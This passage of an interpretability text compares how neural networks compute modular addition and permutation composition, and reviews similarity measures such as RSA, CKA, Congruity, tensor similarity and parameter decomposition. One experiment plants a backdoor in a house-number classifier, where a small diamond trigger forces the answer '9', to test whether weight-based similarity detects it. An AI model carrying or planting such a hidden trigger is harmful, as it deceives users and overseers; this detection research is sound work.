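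Distance irrelevance uses only the network's outputs on ordinary inputs, though it needs the scores as well as the answers. Gradient symmetricity requires access to the embeddings but treats everything after them as a black box. Keeping a single circle means changing the embeddings and then examining the outputs. None of these tests checks directly whether the network multiplies or averages. Zhong and colleagues treat the factor in the scores, rather than the particular circuit, as the defining feature of Pizza, because any linear combination of the two points' coordinates that treats $a$ and $b$ alike must contain $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$.

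This makes Clock and Pizza easier to tell apart than the XOR circuits' output units, which had identical values. But the scores identify the route only if nothing later in the network changes the pattern.

### Pizza's steps with Clock's scores

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found a network where something does. They studied transformers with fixed attention, which should use Pizza, and worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Each neuron in the MLP responds to the midpoint's direction with some shift $\phi$, and adds to the scores a wave shifted by $2\phi$. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

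$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$$

In the most closely examined network, the sum differed from the integral by 3–5%. The sum performs the Pizza algorithm's angle-doubling step with many neurons instead of a few absolute values.

Yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in that network's scores, and the Pizza formula only 86%. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to a circle with twice the frequency, which adds a term proportional to

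$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

When the two numbers are nearly opposite, $\cos w(a-b)$ is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer's score where Pizza's score is weakest. When the numbers are close together, it lowers a score that was already high. The total score therefore depends much less on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had derived the same term from extra circles in their Pizza network, but it contributed little there after training.

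Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the scores that comes from the absolute-value component of ReLU. The Pizza formula explained 99% of that part, and the Clock formula explained 85%. Comparing only the complete scores with the two formulas would therefore have led to the wrong algorithm for this network, even though its attention could not have done the multiplication.

### One algorithm at a higher level

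McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network carry out a single algorithm, which they base on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem concerns moduli that are products of numbers with no common factor. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in both the list 3, 10, 17, … and the list 10, 23, 36, …, and the only such number from 0 to 90 is 10.

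Sets like these are called cosets. The theorem can't divide up addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, whose members lie close together on one of the network's circles. On the circle with frequency 17, for example, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59. A neuron tuned to this circle that responds strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 7 and 52. Its response can narrow the answer down to such a group, but can't easily distinguish between the group's members.

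Other circles separate the right answer from wrong answers that score nearly as high on one circle. One of the Pizza networks above had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Suppose for simplicity that each contributes a Clock score. The right answer gets 1 from each circle, for a total of 3. An answer that is wrong by 7 gets 0.99 from the first, −0.62 from the second and 0.19 from the third, for a total of 0.56. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the frequencies are random, having a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer from all the others with high probability, where $n$ is the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew roughly in proportion to $\log n$.

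They also replaced neurons with fitted waves, in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, one wave in $a$ plus one in $b$ was usually enough. Networks trained modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets.

These results support the claim that the networks combine a few waves. The theorem linking neurons to approximate cosets adds less, because its definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies it, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. Their abstract algorithm also doesn't specify how a network combines $a$ and $b$ on a given circle. They compare it to a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different implementations.

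So far the two groups disagree about the level of description. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for the steps on one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. No experiment on a Clock and a Pizza network would support one usage over the other. Whether the two XOR circuits counted as the same also depended on how many steps we named. Predicting whether two networks will fail on the same kind of input requires the lower-level description, because only Pizza does poorly on nearly opposite numbers.

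### A disc inside a Clock network

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the testable claim that pure Clock circuits are possible in theory but do not arise naturally in practice.

They start from the finding that first-layer neurons receive the sum of two waves, $\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R)$. If the two shifts are equal, this can be rewritten as

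$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$$

Every neuron on that circle then depends only on the midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs the midpoints fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons preserve both original points, so the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needs four coordinates. Under Clock, the inputs would instead form a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would already be at the same point.

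The formula for the neurons rules out Clock by assumption, so the evidence has to come from trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in what the neurons on one circle received, and the pairs $(a, b)$ filled a disc. They then trained hundreds of networks of each type and recorded which pair made each neuron most active. With standard or fixed attention, it was usually a pair with $a$ close to $b$, as we would expect if the shifts are about equal.

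They also repeated Zhong and colleagues' measures on all 59³ triples. Scores for networks with standard attention varied widely and overlapped with scores for networks with fixed attention, so neither measure always separated the two. The most useful comparison is an MLP that has no attention and receives the two embeddings side by side. It formed a torus and had the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance expected of Clock. These scores therefore can't show that attention has multiplied anything.

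The conclusion that standard and fixed attention are very close on every measure seems too strong. The statistical distance between the two types was 0.21 on distance irrelevance but 0.78 on gradient symmetricity. Even the most different types were only about 1.35 apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that with standard attention some first-layer neurons receive an extra term that depends on $a+b$, which averaging can't produce. They describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. Training settings may matter too, since they used much less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than Zhong and colleagues, but this difference can't explain the disc in the published Clock network.

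| Paper | What networks must share to have the same algorithm | Clock and Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The pattern of scores left by multiplying or averaging on a circle | Different algorithms |
| McCracken and colleagues | The use of several frequencies to narrow down the answer | One algorithm, possibly different circuits |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The shape formed by the neurons' inputs, or a linear projection of it | Nearly the same circuit, with pure Clock absent |

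The claims in the first and third rows conflict on the facts, and measurements inside the networks favour the third row's claim about what the MLP receives. Those measurements don't rule out that attention affects the route. Two networks could have similar discs and still differ in their gradients, because the disc describes values on real pairs of numbers, while gradients describe responses to small changes that no real pair produces.

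The third row also depends on a loose standard of sameness. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the disc and the torus in one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, but the projection loses information. A midpoint on the disc determines the two input numbers (unless it is exactly at the centre) but not their order, which the torus preserves. A probe for the first number could therefore tell the two representations apart, although order doesn't affect the sum.

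### Composing permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that compose permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another is equivalent to a single rearrangement. The network receives two permutations and should output the permutation they produce together. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) follows the standard set-up and trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. Every permutation appears in the training pairs, so the test is whether the network can compose pairs it wasn't trained on.

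*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained such networks by an algorithm that generalises Clock. The algorithm represents each permutation as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their composition. It then scores each candidate answer by a character, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and is largest when the candidate is right. For rotations in a plane, this gives Clock's formula up to a constant.

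Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron received only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets of permutations. For example, a neuron might detect whether the composition moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation sends that object to some place $j$, and the second moves the object in some place $i$ to place 1, so the composition moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when $i = j$. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on $i$, and the negative of the corresponding value depending on $j$, so the two cancel when $i = j$.

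A ReLU neuron also outputs 0 when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together they compute an absolute value that is 0 only when the places match. The network does 25 of these tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and their results identify the permutation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two explanations. In the simplest case, the network stores five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation has a matrix, of the kind in the first explanation, that rearranges them. Because each matrix only moves these vectors onto one another, the input a neuron receives from a permutation can take only five values, as the second explanation requires.

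For permutations $x$ and $y$ and a candidate $z$, the score is

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big[v^\top(b-b')\big]$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ run over the five vectors, $v$ is a fixed vector and $\rho$ gives a permutation's matrix. If $z$ is correct, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the identity, so its matrix moves nothing. The product $b^\top\rho b'$ is then large only when $b = b'$, where the ReLU is 0. If $z is wrong, the matrix moves some vector onto another for which the ReLU is positive (provided the five have different dot products with $v$), and this lowers the score. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $x$ to one that depends on $y$ and applies ReLU, so the network doesn't have to multiply the two permutations' matrices.

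To check the explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to write a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far it scores each right answer above the wrong ones, and then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Any guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks the explanation against the real weights. Trying all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, so the proof is informative only if the explanation reduces the computation needed. For this group, the program ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't obtain any useful guarantee using only the two earlier explanations.

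That failure doesn't prove the earlier explanations false, since someone might find a better way to turn them into proofs. For the other 55% of networks, a weaker guarantee could mean that the network works differently or that the bound is too loose. A high guarantee is good evidence about the route, because the program saves time by relying on the structure the explanation attributes to the weights. If that structure were missing, the real scores could be far from the idealised ones and the guarantee would fall, even for a network that answered every pair correctly.

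## Comparing two networks without interpreting them first

Comparing the Clock and Pizza networks took several papers, even though they only do addition. Explaining two language models in that much detail just to find out whether they work alike would be too much work for most researchers. A test that compares two networks without first explaining either would save much of this work.

### Distances between activations

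Philosophers argued about a version of this problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had suggested that a state's content is its position in a space with one dimension for each unit of the network. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could compare contents across networks this way. If one network has three hidden units and another has five, there is no defined distance between a point in the first space and a point in the second. Matching the dimensions by what they stand for would require already having a way to tell when two units have the same content.

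Churchland replied that only a point's position relative to the network's other points matters, whatever the axes are. To compare these relative positions across two networks, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell gave both networks the same inputs, calculated the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. The small networks they trained to name colours arranged the colours similarly, even when the networks had different numbers of hidden units or received the colours in different codes.

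Like other structural relations, the distances between points don't alone determine what a point represents. Laakso and Cottrell's measure avoids this problem by matching points that the same input produced, which adds an informational element to a structural theory of content.

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they compared computational models with recordings of brain activity, because they had to decide which model unit corresponds to which measuring channel. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, also used comparisons between pairs of inputs. Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), is now common in both fields.

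We can apply it to the hidden layers of the two XOR circuits: p and q (OR and AND) in Circuit 1, and r and s ("only a" and "only b") in Circuit 2.

| Pair of inputs | Squared distance in Circuit 1 | Squared distance in Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

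The correlation between the two columns is −1, the lowest possible value. Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, after we subtract each column's average. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or reflection and overall scale. For the two hidden layers, the numerator is 0.25 and each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{1.25}$, so CKA is 0.2.

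Both measures distinguish the hidden layers without anyone having to interpret p, q, r and s. Both give 1 for the two output units, which have identical values.

### Similar representations, different computations

This success depends on the hidden layers containing nothing else. Suppose we again add copies of the inputs a and b to each hidden layer, as a residual stream might. The output units do not use these copies.

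| Hidden layers compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Circuit 1 and Circuit 2, no copies | 0.20 |
| Circuit 1 and Circuit 2, one copy of each input | 0.81 |
| Circuit 1 and Circuit 2, three copies of each input | 0.96 |
| Circuit 1 without copies and Circuit 1 with three copies of each input | 0.76 |

With three copies, the two circuits look almost identical, although their routes differ as much as before. Circuit 1 now resembles Circuit 2 more than it resembles its own version without copies. Linear regression, which researchers also use to compare networks, also fails to tell the circuits apart. With the copies, r = a − q and s = b − q, while p = r + b and q = a − r, so each hidden layer predicts the other perfectly.

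Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a hidden layer can vary while the network's function stays the same. They studied linear networks with two layers, which compute $W_2W_1x$ from an input $x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can replace the weights as follows:

$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}$$

The two changes cancel, so each input still produces the same output as before. But the hidden activations $W_1x$ become $QW_1x$, and unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, the distances between them usually change. With enough hidden units, the activations can take almost any arrangement. In one example, the activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant.

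When Braun and colleagues moved at random among the solutions for a single function, the RSA correlation between networks fluctuated unpredictably. The type of solution mainly determined how well linear regression could predict one network's activations from another's, and whether the networks computed the same function mattered only slightly. They also trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

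Low similarity is therefore poor evidence of a different function. It is also poor evidence of a different route, since multiplying by $Q$ and then by $Q^{-1}$ arguably only rewrites the same steps in other coordinates. High similarity is also poor evidence of the same function, because later layers can use the same activations in different ways. For example, given p and q, one output unit could compute p − q, which is XOR, and another could compute p + q, which is the number of inputs that are on.

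There is an important exception. If we add suitably scaled random noise to the weights, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + c\Big)$$

where $X$ now holds the inputs as columns and $c$ doesn't depend on which solution we choose. The solutions that minimise this loss all have the same similarities between hidden states, and the task determines those similarities. Braun and colleagues found that neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data restricts the hidden layer in this way. Training often favours small weights, so networks may resemble one another more than the full range of solutions would suggest. But someone who relies on this needs evidence that it happened in the networks they are comparing.

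Trained networks also represent some of the properties they compute much more strongly than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify two properties of its input perfectly, one simple and linear, the other hard and highly non-linear. The simple property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations, and the hard one about 5%. By RSA, this network was very similar to networks that computed only the simple property and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on hard properties were sometimes less similar to one another than to networks trained on simple properties of the same inputs.

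This is partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and partly because they can compute a hard property by several routes. Lampinen and colleagues use the example of XOR, where a network can divide up the four inputs in different ways, each discarding different information. Two networks that compute XOR differently may then correctly receive a low similarity score. But we can't tell from the score whether it is low because of the routes, the scale of the activations, or some other property that dominates the variance.

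### Congruity between sets of networks

One way to deal with irrelevant variation is to compare whole sets of networks. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva take this approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call a network an implementation of an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it under one of the permitted alignments. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, so that any network one of them describes, the other describes too. To allow for degrees, they define a distance:

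$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\ \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big)$$

$\Pi_i^{-1}(A_i)$ is the set of implementations of the algorithm $A_i$. The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ between two such sets is the furthest we would have to go from a member of either set to reach the nearest member of the other.

The definition requires a fixed level of abstraction. If we may choose any level, the one-step algorithm "compute the output" describes every network with the right outputs, and Sun and Toneva prove that two networks are then equivalent exactly when they compute the same function. They therefore treat an interpretation as an algorithm together with a level of abstraction.

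Nobody can list every implementation, and the algorithms are unknown anyway, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. Each variant counts as another implementation of the same unknown algorithm.
2. Draw two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first network's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second network's variant.
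3. Do the same with the two networks' roles exchanged.
4. Repeat many times. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the proportions of draws in which variants of the same network were closer, for the first and second network respectively.

The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both about ½ and congruity is about 1. If every variant is closer to its own kind, both are 1 and congruity is 0. To measure closeness, they join the activations from all layers into $H_1$ and $H_2$ and look for the best linear map in each direction:

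$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\Big(\inf_{A}\|AH_1 - H_2\|,\ \inf_{B}\|H_1 - BH_2\|\Big)$$

The maps $A$ and $B$ may not lengthen any vector, which makes the comparison stricter than ordinary regression.

The formula has a weakness if one network's variants are much more alike than the other's. Suppose the first network's variants are nearly identical, while the second's are each at a distance of 1 from them and about 1.4 from one another. The first network's variants are always closest to each other, so $p_1 = 1$. The second's are always closer to the first's than to each other, so $p_2 = 0$. Congruity is then 1, even though the two sets share no members. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal the problem.

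### Tests with known and unknown algorithms

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, which can happen only if no number is missing. The remaining two algorithms look for duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any count occurs twice.

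They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 more networks to implement it. The trained networks had two to six layers and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 numbers, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The score can therefore distinguish routes to the same answer even when the networks differ greatly in size, and the intermediate values suggest that it reflects shared steps.

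The training method makes this test easier than it seems. To ensure that each network implemented its algorithm, Sun and Toneva trained it so that interchange interventions had the effects the algorithm predicts. This pushed networks with the same algorithm to store the same intermediate variables. Ordinary training does not, and it may leave the hidden layer largely unconstrained, as the linear networks showed.

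The next test used ordinary language models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had concluded that GPT-2 Small and Medium share one circuit and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

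The result agrees with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and architectural details, either of which could make the activations less alike even if the routes were the same. Better evidence would come from two models in one family that use different circuits, or from models in different families that use the same circuit. Sun and Toneva also couldn't fully explain some exceptions, such as the higher congruity between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium.

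They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. They had expected this because those tokens depend more on grammar than on meaning. But 0.48 is slightly above the average for different sorting algorithms, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same experiment.

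In the experiment on indirect objects, the variants relied on a circuit that other researchers had already found, which seems to defeat the purpose of comparing networks before interpreting them. Sun and Toneva answer that the method needs only a list of components that don't matter individually, which takes much less work to find than a minimal circuit.

Backup components make that answer less convincing. In the network that contains both XOR circuits, we can delete p, r or s alone without changing any output. Deleting p leaves only Circuit 2 complete, while deleting r and s leaves only Circuit 1 complete. Under congruity, both of the resulting networks would count as implementations of one interpretation.

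The theory behind the method also gives less support than it appears to. Sun and Toneva prove that if two interpretations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

where $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the models' outputs and $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ measures how sensitive activations are to changes in the circuit. The errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ come from an assumption that a linear map can turn each layer's activations into the model's output, and another can turn the output back into the activations. The bound is supposed to show that very different activations imply different interpretations. But one of the paper's own lemmas proves, from the same assumption, that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero,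 and the bound can't rule out equivalence.

The assumption is also doubtful for intermediate steps. In Circuit 1, the output is 0 both when p and q are both off and when they are both on, so no map could recover the hidden state from the output. The experiments, which don't depend on this theorem, are the better reason to take Congruity seriously.

### Tensor similarity

Activations depend on which inputs we choose, so another approach compares the weights. The difficulty is that many changes to the weights make no difference to what a network computes, such as listing its hidden units in another order. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a score called tensor similarity that discounts such changes. It applies to networks that use multiplication in place of the usual non-linear functions. A bilinear layer, for example, computes

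$$f(x) = D\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big)$$

where $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each output is then a polynomial in the inputs (with an extra input fixed at 1 to allow for constants), and the weights determine its coefficients. We can write the coefficients as a table, or tensor, and average the entries that differ only in the order of the inputs, since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same term. Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between two such tensors. With the weighting that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose, it equals

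$$\mathrm{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2\ \mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|^2}}$$

for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, but it requires no sampling. For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

The polynomials $a + b - 2ab$ and $(a - b)^2$ both compute XOR on binary inputs. Like Circuit 1 and Circuit 2, one uses a sum and the other a difference. Their tensor similarity is $4/\sqrt{72}$, or about 0.47. The score distinguishes them because they differ on non-binary inputs, as the ReLU versions of the two circuits did.

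To see what happens when the functions are the same everywhere, consider two ways to multiply a pair of numbers:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

One bilinear layer can compute the left side with a single unit, and another can compute the right side with two units that square a sum and a difference. The two layers have identical coefficients, so their tensor similarity is 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that the score can be used to verify "identical internal logic", but for a single layer it shows only that the functions are the same.

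In deeper networks, the score depends partly on the route. Comparing all the coefficients would take too much computation, so the method averages over the order of inputs one layer at a time. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ in its first layer and squares it in the second, while another first computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and then multiplies them. Both return $x_1^2x_2^2$, but their first layers have no terms in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation given for bilinear networks yields a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor, but a low score no longer guarantees that the functions differ, because the networks may just divide the same computation differently between layers.

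The experiments mostly concern changes in function. In one, researchers trained a network to read house numbers from photographs, then trained it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. This backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. The researchers compared versions of the network saved before and after the change. Each figure below is the average similarity between versions from the same period minus the average similarity between versions from different periods, so a higher figure means the measure shows the change more clearly.

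| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs works best if we already know what triggers a backdoor. We usually don't, which is why tensor similarity is useful. It also registers differences on inputs that would never occur, since random numbers from a normal distribution don't look like photographs. Someone looking for backdoors may want this, but some of those differences will be irrelevant to someone comparing explanations of normal behaviour.

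The researchers also followed a two-layer language model through training, where tensor similarity showed clearer stages than the other measures did. The main limitation of tensor similarity is that nobody can calculate it exactly for most current language models, because they use non-linear functions that aren't polynomials.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition also works with the weights, but it takes one network apart instead of comparing two. Researchers introduced an attribution-based version in early 2025 and a stochastic version later that year. The stochastic version writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

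$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Piece $c$ reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. For each input, a small trained function estimates how much each piece matters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies every piece by a random number between its estimated importance and 1, and requires the network's output to stay nearly the same. Weakening or removing a piece with an importance of 0 should therefore barely change the output. A penalty on the total importance favours explanations that use few pieces at a time.

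Sparse dictionaries also favour few active parts, but the pieces here have to add up to the network's own weights. We can see what difference this makes with the ReLU versions of the XOR circuits. Their first-layer weights are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

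Each matrix consists of a single piece, which reads $a + b$ in Circuit 1 and $a - b$ in Circuit 2. Dividing either matrix into a piece for a and a piece for b would give a higher penalty. In Circuit 2, the single piece matters for two of the four inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). With separate pieces, one matters for each of those inputs and both matter for (1, 1), where they have to cancel, which makes four in total. In Circuit 1, the total is three with a single piece and four with separate pieces.

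Parameter decomposition can tell apart the routes by which a network computes two output units, even when the units have identical values on every binary input. A transcoder trained only on those inputs and outputs could not do this.

Comparing two networks' lists of pieces doesn't by itself settle whether they share a route. If we double the weights into p and halve the weights out of it, the pieces change but the computation arguably doesn't. As with any comparison of weights, we have to decide which differences to ignore. The early demonstrations also used small networks whose mechanisms researchers already knew, so they are limited evidence about large language models.

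Redundant routes are also still a problem. In the network with both XOR circuits, the pieces have to include the weights of both. But either circuit is enough to switch the output on for the input (1, 0), so the penalty is lower if only one of them counts as important. The other circuit's weights would still appear in the decomposition, but their estimated importance would be wrong, as if the network never used them.
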